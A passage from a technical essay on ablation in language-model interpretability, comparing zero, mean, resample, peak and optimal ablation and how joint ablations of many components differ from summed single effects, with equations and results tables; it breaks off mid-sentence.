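If the term in brackets points the same way as $\delta_\ell$, the disturbance grows from layer to layer even where nothing new is ablated. If it points the opposite way, the layer damps the disturbance. Ablating more components adds more terms $a_\ell$ and leaves fewer components in $f_\ell$ to respond to the disturbance. If the researcher fixes every head and MLP block, the term in brackets is zero, so the layers neither amplify nor damp the disturbance.

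There is good evidence that networks damp small disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed over long stretches and then switched at a boundary. A path typically crossed only one such boundary, although hundreds or thousands of the network's units turned on or off along the way. Randomly initialised models had no such stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size.

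Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far an activation can be moved before this protection fails. For 30 five-token prompts, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction without changing its length, then measured how far the residual stream had moved at the second-to-last layer. This movement stays near zero for small angles, a pattern called an activation plateau. They recorded the angle at which the movement passed a fixed threshold.

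Their main interest was in mixtures of two directions. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which each direction alone breaks the plateau, and let $\varphi$ set the proportions of the mixture. The angle $\alpha$ at which the mixture breaks it fits

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1 .$$

With $p=2$, a mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as a pure direction, when each direction is measured in units of its own threshold. With a larger $p$, the mixture must be larger to break it. The median $p$ was 2.02 for random directions and 2.30 for directions with a recognisable meaning, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". The pattern held in five other models. For two equally sensitive directions, $p=2.3$ lets an even mixture be only about 5% larger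 before the plateau breaks.

One can extend the fitted formula from two directions to many, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only pairs. Suppose $n$ disturbances of equal size lie along $n$ separate, equally sensitive directions, and $t$ is the size at which one of them alone would break the plateau. Together they break it once each reaches

$$t\,n^{-1/p} .$$

A hundred disturbances together reach $t$ if each is 10% of $t$ at $p=2$, or 13.5% at $p=2.3$. If they all point in the same direction, they add up, and 1% of $t$ each is enough. Damping can therefore suppress the effect of each of a hundred ablations done singly but fail when all are done at once. An experimenter would see a hundred effects near zero and one large joint effect, and might infer that the components interact in an intricate way when their combined disturbance had only crossed a threshold.

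This calculation is optimistic for a real knockout because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the stream at one early layer, whereas ablated components sit at many depths. They cite an earlier finding that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement, so a disturbance from a late component is probably damped less. They leave open whether plateaus reflect error correction or some more general robustness from training, but the threshold matters for ablation either way.

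Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied what layers do to a state that is already unnatural, using Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they shuffled each coordinate separately across a sample of natural activations, which keeps the mean and spread of every coordinate but destroys the relations between coordinates. This is close to a resample ablation at the finest possible grain. They also drew states from a Gaussian with the same means and covariances as natural activations.

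Natural activations get moderately longer as they pass through a block of layers. Artificial ones often get shorter, which is unlikely by chance in so many dimensions. At the layers where the difference was clearest, a natural activation had a higher growth rate than a Gaussian one at least 96% of the time in the models compared, and shuffled activations were even easier to distinguish from natural ones. The layers evidently respond to the combination of values, since each coordinate of a shuffled activation is ordinary on its own.

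As artificial states then pass through further layers, their growth approaches the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the network moves the states back to more natural regions. However, a state may end up in a different natural region from the one its input belongs to. They found that natural activations sit in separate basins with barriers between them. Within each basin, layers draw nearby states together.

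In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the activation at the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" across such a barrier, into the basin where refusals lie, made the model refuse to answer. The activations at later tokens also tended to fall on the refusal side. Damping pulls a small disturbance back, but once the state has crossed a barrier, the same dynamics can keep it on the wrong side. After a large ablation, the residual stream could look natural again by the last layer and still be in a state that belongs to a different prompt.

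Finlayson and colleagues attribute the correction mainly to the MLP blocks. If that is right, a joint ablation that includes MLP blocks both adds disturbances and removes components that would correct them. This may also explain why GPT-2 Small fails the IOI task without its eleven later MLP blocks. This is a conjecture, because Finlayson and colleagues ablated no components and didn't test GPT-2. In many of their measurements, they also removed all context except a start token.

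### Joint effects against summed single effects

These mechanisms imply that ablating components together can do more or less damage than the sum of their individual effects. Compounding rescaling and broken plateaus raise the damage above that sum, while conflicts that disappear when the whole group is ablated lower it. Delisle and Tan (2026) report one comparison in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* in which both effects seem to occur together.

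Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, in certain coordinates at certain token positions. In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, they are so large that 99.9% of the variance of the residual stream lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). A sparse autoencoder trained on this stream tends to rebuild PC1 from dozens of features. Each feature points partly along PC1 and partly in other directions, and the parts in other directions cancel.

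Delisle and Tan give a version with two features. Let the activation be $a\mathbf v$, with $\mathbf v$ the unit vector along PC1 and $\mathbf u$ a unit vector at right angles to it. The features are

$$\mathbf d_\pm=\cos\theta\,\mathbf v\pm\sin\theta\,\mathbf u ,$$

and each enters with the coefficient $a/(2\cos\theta)$, so that their sum is exactly $a\mathbf v$. Removing one of them leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, of which $\tfrac14a^2\tan^2\theta$ lies outside PC1. Removing both leaves a squared error of $a^2$, with nothing outside PC1. Once $\theta$ exceeds 60°, taking out one feature does more harm by this measure than taking out the pair.

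They picked the 50 features in the trained autoencoder that most damaged Qwen's predictions when removed one at a time. They zeroed each feature alone, then all 50 together. They then repeated both experiments, zeroing only the part of each feature along PC1 or only the part outside it. The table gives the increase in the model's loss, in nats per predicted token.

| What they removed | Sum of the 50 single effects | Joint effect |
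|---|---|---|
| Whole features | 5.504 | 5.652 |
| Only the parts along PC1 | 0.276 | 4.433 |
| Only the parts outside PC1 | 5.072 | 1.982 |

The other rows show that the almost perfect additivity in the first row is a coincidence. (The joint loss of 5.652 nats in the first row means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 285.) Along PC1, the joint effect is 16 times the sum of the single effects, because removing one feature leaves the other 49 to supply most of that direction. Outside PC1, the joint effect is only 39% of the sum, as one would expect if each single removal breaks a cancellation and the joint removal takes out much of both sides. A ratio near 1 between joint and summed effects is therefore no evidence that the components act independently.

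Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found massive activations can be mostly independent of the input. If that is so here, removing PC1 deletes little information about the text, and most of the 4.433 nats of damage in the PC1 row comes from removing a constant that later layers rely on, much as in the example with twenty heads.

The comparison is possible only for this model, because for the others Delisle and Tan report joint ablations of a differently chosen set of features, which can't be compared with the sums for the top 50. It is also flawed, because the single and joint effects apparently come from different number formats. The joint ablation overflowed the usual 16-bit floating-point format, which can't represent numbers above 65,504, so it evidently drove some internal value beyond that limit. Delisle and Tan repeated it in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range and less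 precision. The small gap in the first row may therefore be due to rounding, but the large differences in the other two rows probably aren't.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) found that joint effects were consistently smaller than the sum of the individual effects in Geneformer, a transformer that reads a single cell's gene activity as a sequence of gene tokens. He ablated sparse autoencoder features using the method of a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026). That method zeroes a feature in the autoencoder, computes how much the reconstruction changes, and adds only that change to the intact stream. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors therefore don't enter the ablated run.

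For 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect was a median of 0.74 times the sum of the single effects. Kendiukhov then tested eight triplets, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, in 200 cells per condition. With $d$ for the standardised change in a feature at layer 17, the ratio is

$$R_{ABC}=\frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|} .$$

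The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects averaged 0.59 for the seven triplets from a single pathway. Of 5,000 downstream effects, 4,703 were smaller than the sum, 290 were about equal to it and only 7 were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the model stores pathway information redundantly and that the redundancy increases as more features are ablated. A larger ablation can still have a larger total effect when the ratio falls. If the single effects are equal, ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets give joint effects of about 1.5 and 1.8 times a single one.

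Ratios below 1 can also arise without redundancy. The denominator adds absolute values, so two features that push a target in opposite directions produce a ratio below 1 even when their effects add exactly. For instance, effects of +0.5 and −0.3 sum to 0.2, and the ratio is 0.25. The features are also in different layers. If the layer-0 feature acts partly through the layer-11 feature, the sum of their separate effects counts the shared effect twice and the joint ablation counts it once, even though neither feature duplicates the other. The one triplet that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the average for triplets from a single pathway, which suggests that redundancy within pathways is not the whole explanation.

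## How do zero, mean and resample ablation compare on sets of components?

The values that the experimenter inserts determine whether a joint ablation removes an offset or breaks an agreement. The replacement rule sets what each ablated component writes and, when the experimenter ablates a set, whether the inserted values are consistent with each other.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, compare the rules by splitting a head's output into two parts:

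$$a_j(x)=\mu_j+\delta_j(x),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average output of head $j$ over a reference set and $\delta_j(x)$ is its deviation from that average on input $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resample ablation swaps in a donor's deviation. When a researcher resamples a whole set, all the deviations can come from one donor, or each can come from its own.

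| Rule | Averages | Variation between inputs | Agreement among the replaced components | Agreement with the retained components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Lost | Lost | Nothing left to agree | Lost, along with any offset the retained components rely on |
| Mean | Kept | Lost | Each is at its own average, a combination that may never occur | Kept only for what is constant across the reference set |
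| Resample, one donor | Kept, averaged over donors | Natural amount, but follows the donor | Kept | Lost wherever the donor differs from the input |
| Resample, separate donors | Kept, averaged over donors | Natural amount in each component alone | Lost | Lost, usually in many directions at once |

### One donor or many

We can calculate how much the choice of donors matters. Let $O$ be the squared length of the summed averages $\sum_j\mu_j$. Let $V$ be the average squared length of the summed deviations $\sum_j\delta_j(x)$, and let $W$ be what $V$ would be if the components varied independently. $V$ is larger than $W$ if the components tend to write the same thing, and smaller if they tend to cancel.

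| Rule | Variation in the inserted total (naturally $V$) | Mean squared distance from the original total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | $O+V$ |
| Mean | $0$ | $V$ |
| Resample, one donor | $V$ | $2V$ |
| Resample, separate donors | $W$ | $V+W$ |

The distances follow because the donors are independent of $x$, so the variances add. The distances cover only what the set writes at one token position, before the intact components respond.

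By this measure, mean ablation moves the stream least. Resampling from one donor doubles the squared distance, but the new total is one that the set produces on some input. If the components' outputs are positively correlated, separate donors move the total less than one donor does, but the result may never occur naturally. A researcher who judged the rules by distance alone would then prefer separate donors to a single one, overlooking whether the new total is realistic.

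The difference between one donor and many grows with the size of the set. If $k$ components vary equally and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, then

$$\frac{V}{W}=1+(k-1)\rho .$$

For two components with a correlation of 0.1, the ratio is 1.1, so it hardly matters whether they share a donor. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small had the same pairwise correlation, the ratio would be 15.3, and using separate donors would shrink the typical deviation of the heads' total to about a quarter of its natural length.

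Components that cancel, as in Grant and colleagues' toy example, have the opposite problem. Their $V$ is zero, so mean ablation and resampling from a single donor leave the stream unchanged, but resampling each component from a separate donor adds noise that the intact network never contained.

Resampling methods differ in whether they take all the inserted values from the same input. The circuit-discovery algorithm of Conmy and colleagues pairs each prompt with one corrupted prompt and takes the values for all removed edges from it, so the inserted values agree with each other. Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing a hypothesis about how a network computes its answer, replaces activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, drawn separately for different branches of the computation. Performance should hold up if the hypothesis is correct and complete, because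 such a hypothesis specifies which agreements between components matter. If performance drops, the hypothesis may be wrong about what a component carries, or it may have left out one of these agreements.

Many recent studies of head sets avoid the question by not using donors. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks a model's heads and zeroes the first 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to all of them, at every token position. When all the heads are zeroed, the model has only its MLP blocks left.

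### Every replacement as a dose

Even for a single unit, zero, mean and resample ablation can be interventions of very different strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on a common scale. Their scale applies to a unit whose activation differs between two classes of input, such as true and false statements. Each prompt $x$ has a partner $x'$ of the opposite class, and the unit has the activations $a(x)$ and $a(x')$. Let

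$$m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x),\qquad \lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

In this subsection $\Delta$ is the contrast within the pair, not the ablation loss gap. The dose $\lambda$ describes where a replacement value $v$ lies relative to the pair. If $v=a(x)$, then $m-v=\Delta/2$ and the dose is $+1$, which corresponds to the clean model. If $v=a(x')$, the dose is $-1$, which corresponds to a complete swap to the other class. The midpoint $m$ has a dose of 0 and carries no information about the class.

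Suppose a neuron has the activation 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, $m=3$ and $\Delta=-2$. Zero ablation has the dose

$$\lambda(0)=\frac{2m}{\Delta}=\frac{2\cdot3}{-2}=-3 ,$$

which is far beyond a complete swap. The neuron's activation is now lower than on any false statement, so later components receive an exaggerated signal for "false". Zero is neutral only if the midpoint happens to be zero.

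Mean ablation inserts the average $\bar a$ of a reference set, which gives a dose of $2(m-\bar a)/\Delta$. If every pair has activations 4 and 2 and half the reference statements are true, $\bar a=3$ and the dose is 0. If a fraction $q$ of the reference statements belongs to the prompt's class, the dose is $2q-1$, so a reference set with 75% true statements gives a true statement a dose of $+0.5$. But real pairs differ, and a pair with a small contrast gets a large dose. For a pair with activations 4 and 3.6, the same replacement value of 3 gives a dose of $-4$. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value.

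In resample ablation, the dose depends on the donor. A donor of the same class has a dose near $+1$ and changes almost nothing, while one of the opposite class has a dose near $-1$. With a balanced set of donors, the two are roughly equally likely, and the variance of the dose is at least 1. Ahmad and colleagues measured variances of 1.35 to 2.48. If the donors are ordinary text on which the unit averages $b$, the average dose is $2(m-b)/\Delta$. When $b$ is near zero, this amounts to zero ablation with added noise.

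They tested the scale on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged statements as true or false, each getting between 478 and 598 pairs right. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set the core to eight doses from $+1$ to $-7$ and measured what downstream units contributed to the verdict.

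To measure the contribution of a downstream unit $r$, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner prompt and recorded how much the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. For doses between $-1$ and $+1$, this contribution followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes through routes other than the core, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$, which they call a counterweight, works against the core even in the intact model. When an experimenter weakens the core, that opposition weakens too, so the unit appears to compensate for the damage.

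Of the 81 downstream directions that the core can influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines on the doses $+1$, $0$ and $-1$, then tested them on $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The median error was at most 9% of a direction's response range, and the out-of-sample $R^2$ was between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so these results show that the response is smooth but don't rule out other smooth curves. The response saturates beyond full inversion, so they claim the law only for $|\lambda|\le1$. Zero ablation of the example neuron corresponds to a dose of $-3$, which is outside that range.

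They also tested the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. On this account, at least some of the self-repair that Wang and colleagues found is opposition that was already present before the ablation. This may also explain why studies report different amounts of self-repair, since Wang and colleagues used mean ablation while Rushing and Nanda resampled from general text.

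The fitted line doesn't directly give the effect of a zero or mean ablation, because Ahmad and colleagues fitted it with mirrored doses, so that when the core moved down on one prompt it moved up by the same amount on the partner. Zero and mean ablation insert the same value on both prompts. In their linear model, the core's influence on $E_r$ then cancels for any constant, leaving $\mathrm{own}_r$. The constant can still shift the answers. Zeroing the example neuron has a dose of $-3$ on the true statement and $+3$ on the false one, and it pushes the model towards "false" on both. The two doses average to zero, just as for mean ablation, so a score averaged over both classes can hide the bias.

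### From one direction to a large set

Ahmad and colleagues argue that in their linear model, replacing several core units still amounts to a single dose for each downstream unit. To see how that dose depends on the size of the set, let $w_j$ be the weight with which the downstream unit reads component $j$. Treating the weighted sum as one activation gives

$$\lambda_r=\frac{2\sum_j w_j\,(m_j-v_j)}{\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j}.$$

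Under zero ablation, every component with an offset adds to the numerator, even if it carries no information about the class. Suppose the downstream unit reads the example neuron and ten components that write 3 on every input, all with a weight of 1. Zeroing the neuron alone gives a dose of $-3$, while zeroing all eleven gives $2\cdot33/(-2)=-33$. The dose stays at 0 under mean ablation and at $-1$ under a swap with the partner prompt.

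No real network would stay linear that far, but the example shows why a set can receive a much larger dose than any of its members. With separate donors, each informative component gets its own dose, near $+1$ or $-1$, and $\lambda_r$ averages these conflicting doses. The dose is a good summary if the downstream unit uses only the sum, but a poor one if the unit responds to which components agree.

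The paper's evidence on more than one component is limited. In the models with two core neurons, changing both moved the downstream units more than changing either alone, and at low doses the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the other neuron still carries when only one is fixed. On the IOI task, two heads that suppress copied names had a joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Because the effects didn't add up in either case, they can't simply be extrapolated to a hundred components.

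The design also leaves out most of what makes a large knockout hard to interpret. The rest of the network stays intact, and the main tests keep the core neurons within their natural range. Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but replacing one or two neurons barely changes the length of the stream. They chose the downstream directions for promoting or suppressing words such as "true" and "false", and they tested only one question format in the four larger models. They also state that their results do not rule out units that switch on only under ablation, the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues warn about.

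The result shows that two ablation rules can remove the same unit with doses that differ in strength, and even in sign, from prompt to prompt. A researcher can calculate these doses from the unit's activations before running the ablation.

### When only the size of the effect changes

If the components' averages are close to zero, zero and mean ablation insert nearly the same values, so they must give nearly the same result. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) provide an example with large sets in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They looked for the units in seven language models that respond most strongly to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each unit is a single coordinate of the residual stream after a layer, so ablating it overwrites whatever earlier components wrote there. They ablated the top 1% of units for each phenomenon (768 units in GPT2-XL)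 and tested whether the model still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

The drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral. This adds little support to the result, because the mean activations in these models were only about 0.0001 or less in size, which made mean ablation almost a repeat of zero ablation. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, where many means differ clearly from zero.

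Zero and mean ablation can also agree when the effect is large. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocked out the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B it had identified as most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, with standard deviations of about 6 points across samples of the data. On plain arithmetic it fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. Knocking out five random heads lowered the GSM8K result by only about 6%. Either method is therefore enough to tell that the selected heads matter for mathematics. The two give different estimates of how much they matter, although the differences here are within the noise.

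Neither case tests what happens to agreement among the replaced components. Zero and mean ablation both remove all variation, so they can break the same agreement in the same way, and comparing them mainly checks for lost offsets.

### When the conclusion changes

The choice of ablation rule matters more when a claim depends on the difference between two sets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared their selected units with random sets of the same size, and the advantage of the selected units varied with the rule.

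| Rule and share of units ablated | Average drop in accuracy, selected units | Average drop in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Zero, 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Mean, 1% | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| Zero, 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Zero-ablating the selected 1% of units did 4.5 times as much damage as zero-ablating random units. Under mean ablation the ratio fell to 1.35, because ablating random units did more damage while the damage from ablating the selected units hardly changed. The selected units still matter more than random ones, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this result as confirmation, but most of the measured drop no longer depends on which units they chose. The same happens under zero ablation when the set grows to 5% of units.

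The increase for random units probably comes from only some of the seven models. If random mean ablation affects the five models with near-zero means about as much as random zero ablation does, GPT2-XL and Gemma must account for nearly all of the increase, at about 14 extra points each on average. The procedure may be partly responsible. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the inserted value as a mean over all units in all layers, which could mean that every unit gets the same number. That number would be wrong for most units in a model whose unit averages differ, and the ablation would lose the usual advantage of mean ablation, that each component keeps its own offset.

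Park and colleagues, by contrast, chose zero ablation over mean ablation for their main experiments. They were comparing heads that had become active during reasoning training with heads that were active only in the original model. In a pilot test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mean-ablating five heads from either group lowered the score on AMC, a set of mathematics competition problems, from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation barely distinguished the groups.

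Their practical reason is sound. Competition problems and the model's long answers vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, so there is no obvious reference set for computing the mean at a given position. But separating the two sets of heads does not by itself make an ablation rule better. The sets may matter about equally, and the larger differences under zero ablation may come from lost offsets.

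The main results leave that possibility open. When Park and colleagues zeroed five to ten reasoning heads in the 1.5B model, the AMC score fell from 66.2 to 59.0, but zeroing heads from the original model lowered it further, to 53.0. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, zeroing the reasoning heads did more damage, lowering the score from 26.6 to 16.6, compared with 23.3 for heads from the original model. Zeroing heads selected from a trivia task reduced the score to zero on all four benchmarks. This more likely means that the model could no longer produce usable answers than that the trivia heads are responsible for mathematical reasoning. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, not as a measure of what the heads normally do.

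Circuit tests are also sensitive to the choice of ablation, because they usually replace most of the network. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, tested its selected heads both by ablating them and by keeping only them and ablating the rest. It used mean ablation, then repeated both tests with zero ablation. Ablating the selected heads still hurt performance, but the results of keeping only a selected set became more variable. In Llama-3B, one comparison set did well when kept alone, but ablating it did much less damage than ablating the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, in which case a high score doesn't show that the remaining heads normally perform the task.

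### Peak ablation and the size of the set

The ranking of the ablation rules can change as a set grows. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, an early comparison on very large sets, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated random attention neurons (single coordinates of what a head computes before its output matrix) in steps of 10% until none were left. They expected damage from both the loss of information and the noise from moving a neuron away from its usual value, which resemble Li and Janson's deletion and spoofing.

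To reduce the noise, they proposed peak ablation, which divides a neuron's activations into small bins and replaces each activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin. For a neuron with a single symmetric peak, this is almost the same as the mean. For a neuron with two peaks, the mean can lie between them at a value the neuron rarely takes, whereas the peak is a value it takes often. They compared peak, mean and zero ablation with resampling from random characters, random tokens and generated text. The table gives the percentage of tokens that two of their models predicted correctly.

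| Replacement | Mistral 7B, 50% ablated | Mistral 7B, 90% ablated | RoBERTa, 50% ablated | RoBERTa, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 51.3 | 11.7 | 52.6 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 10.8 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 9.5 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
| Random characters | 27.0 | 1.0 | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| Random tokens | 26.1 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| Generated text | 17.9 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 2.3 |

The intact models scored 60.1% and 73.0%. Peak ablation did the least damage in Mistral with either 50% or 90% of neurons replaced. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, it was the best of the three constants at 50% but the worst at 90%. Values that are typical for each neuron separately may not be typical in combination, and the combination matters more when 90% of the neurons are replaced. In a vision transformer, the three constants gave statistically indistinguishable results.

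At 50% ablation, resampling did far more damage than any constant. When the activations of 90% of Mistral's neurons were resampled from random characters, the cross-entropy loss was 12.7, higher than the 10.4 that a model would get by giving all 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary the same probability. A model that had only lost information could still spread its probability across tokens, so the inserted activations must have made this one assign high probability to wrong tokens.

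These donors are much harsher than usual because random characters resemble neither the test text nor a matched prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that resampling from suitable donors is worse than inserting a constant. No constant was best throughout. In Pochinkov and colleagues' RoBERTa results, peak ablation was the best constant when half the neurons were ablated, and zero ablation was the best at nine tenths. A constant chosen for single components or a smaller set may therefore be a poor choice for a larger one.

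## What does optimal ablation fix, and what does it leave?

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in 2024, replaces the values of the ablated components with constants fitted to the set being ablated, rather than constants chosen in advance. These constants carry no information about the input, and the experimenter chooses the ones that harm the model's performance least, without changing anything else in the model. The result measures how well the model could still have done the task without these components.

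### The least harmful constant

A total ablation sets component $A$ to a value $Z$ that is statistically independent of the input $X$. $Z$ can be a constant or come from a random donor.

Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss against the intact model when the experimenter always inserts the constant $a$:

$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X,a),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big).$$

Optimal ablation inserts the constant $a^*$ that minimises $g$, and its ablation loss gap is $\Delta_{\text{opt}}=g(a^*)$.

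No total ablation has a smaller gap, and the proof is short. Take any total ablation with replacement value $Z$. Because $Z$ is independent of $X$, learning that $Z$ has the value $z$ doesn't change the distribution of $X$, so the expected loss given $Z=z$ is just $g(z)$. Averaging over $Z$ gives

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_Z\,[g(Z)]\;\ge\;g(a^*)=\Delta_{\text{opt}},$$

since an average can't be lower than the smallest value. Resample ablation, for example, amounts to drawing a constant at random for each input, and no such lottery beats using the best constant every time. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because there the inserted value reveals something about $X$.

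Li and Janson conclude that the whole excess $\Delta-\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is spoofing. The constant $a^*$ gives the model no more information about the input than the other replacement does, yet it causes less damage, so missing information can't explain the difference. They don't claim that $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is free of spoofing.

There is no formula for $a^*$, so in practice it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean over the task's inputs. If gradient descent doesn't reach the best value, the measured gap is larger than the true $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$.

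### When the mean is already optimal

Mean ablation is a special case. Suppose the model's output depends linearly on the component,

$$\mathcal{M}_A(X,a)=K(X)\,a+b(X),$$

with $K(X)$ independent of $A(X)$, and suppose the loss is squared error. Then

$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert K(X)\,(a-A(X))\big\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[K^\top K]\,a=\mathbb{E}[K^\top K\,A(X)]$. By independence, the right-hand side equals $\mathbb{E}[K^\top K]\,\mathbb{E}[A(X)]$, so $a=\mathbb{E}[A(X)]$ minimises the loss.

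When a model's output isn't linear in a component's output, the mean can be a very poor replacement for it. Suppose a component outputs 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, and the model's answer depends only on whether that output exceeds 0.5. The mean is 1, so mean ablation changes the answer on nine inputs out of ten, while replacing the output with 0 changes it on only one. Transformers aren't linear in this way, because layer normalisation, attention, MLP blocks and the final softmax come between a component and the model's output. How far the mean is from optimal therefore has to be measured.

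### Two components with a constant product

The proof also applies to a set of components if $a$ stands for the list of all their activations and the experimenter minimises over the whole list jointly. A constructed example shows that fitting each constant separately is not enough.

Two components both output $s$, which is $+1$ on half of the inputs and $-1$ on the other half. The model multiplies them, so its output is always 1. The loss is squared error. If the experimenter replaces one component with a constant $a$, the output becomes $as$, and the average error is

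$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(-a-1)^2=a^2+1 .$$

The best constant for either component alone is therefore 0, with an error of 1. If the experimenter replaces both, the error is $(a_1a_2-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $a_1a_2=1$.

| Rule for replacing both components | Inserted values | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Resample, separate donors | $+1$ or $-1$, drawn independently | 2 |
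| Resample, one donor | The same sign twice | 0 |
| Constants optimised separately | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Constants optimised jointly | 1 and 1 | 0 |

With separate donors, the product is 1 half the time and $-1$ the other half, giving errors of 0 and 4. With one shared donor, the product is always 1, so the error is always 0. One-donor resampling is a total ablation, and here it does less damage than the separately optimised constants. The proof's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a set of constants that are each optimal alone.

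The joint gap is also smaller than either single gap. This is correct because the output is the same for every input, so the model can produce it without information about $s$. Ablating one copy does damage only because nothing then cancels the other copy's sign.

The constants 1 and 1 work only for ablating this pair together. Replacing one component with 1 and leaving the other intact gives an error of 2, twice that of zero ablation. The values 100 and 0.01 also give a perfect score for the pair, even though neither component ever outputs them, because the criterion doesn't measure whether a value is natural.

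Gradient descent can also fail here. It starts from the means, and if these are exactly $(0,0)$, the constants never move because the error has no slope there. Means from a finite sample are usually slightly off zero, though, and the two components have the same sample mean because they are identical. Descent then leads to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$.

### Training the constants with the circuit

Each candidate circuit requires ablating a different set of edges, so each has its own best constants. Li and Janson fit one constant per component and send it along every ablated edge out of that component, so ablating all of a component's outgoing edges is still equivalent to ablating the component.

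A separate constant for each edge would also count as total ablation, but it would require fitting many more numbers and might increase what the model can compute. Given GPT-2 Small's dimensions, shared constants come to about 19,000 numbers, compared with about 4 million for separate ones. The circuit experiments also use the same constant at every token position except the first, which always holds the same padding token. For an attention head, the constant replaces the 64 numbers that the head computes before its output matrix, so the ablated head can only write in directions that the original head could write in.

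Using these constants in a greedy search would take a lot of compute. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm ablates the edges one at a time and leaves each one ablated if the loss rises by less than a threshold. With optimal ablation, each test would need newly fitted constants. A full fit takes 10,000 training batches and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges in this representation, so a single pass would need about 325 million batches. Li and Janson therefore ran the greedy search with counterfactual ablation, then fitted constants only for the circuits it produced.

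Their own method, uniform gradient sampling, searches for the circuit and trains the constants in the same run. Every edge $k$ has a number $\theta_k$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. If the edge comes from component $A_j$, it passes on a blend of the original activation and the constant:

$$\alpha_k A_j(x)+(1-\alpha_k)\,a_j .$$

The algorithm draws a new $\alpha_k$ at random each time it runs the model:

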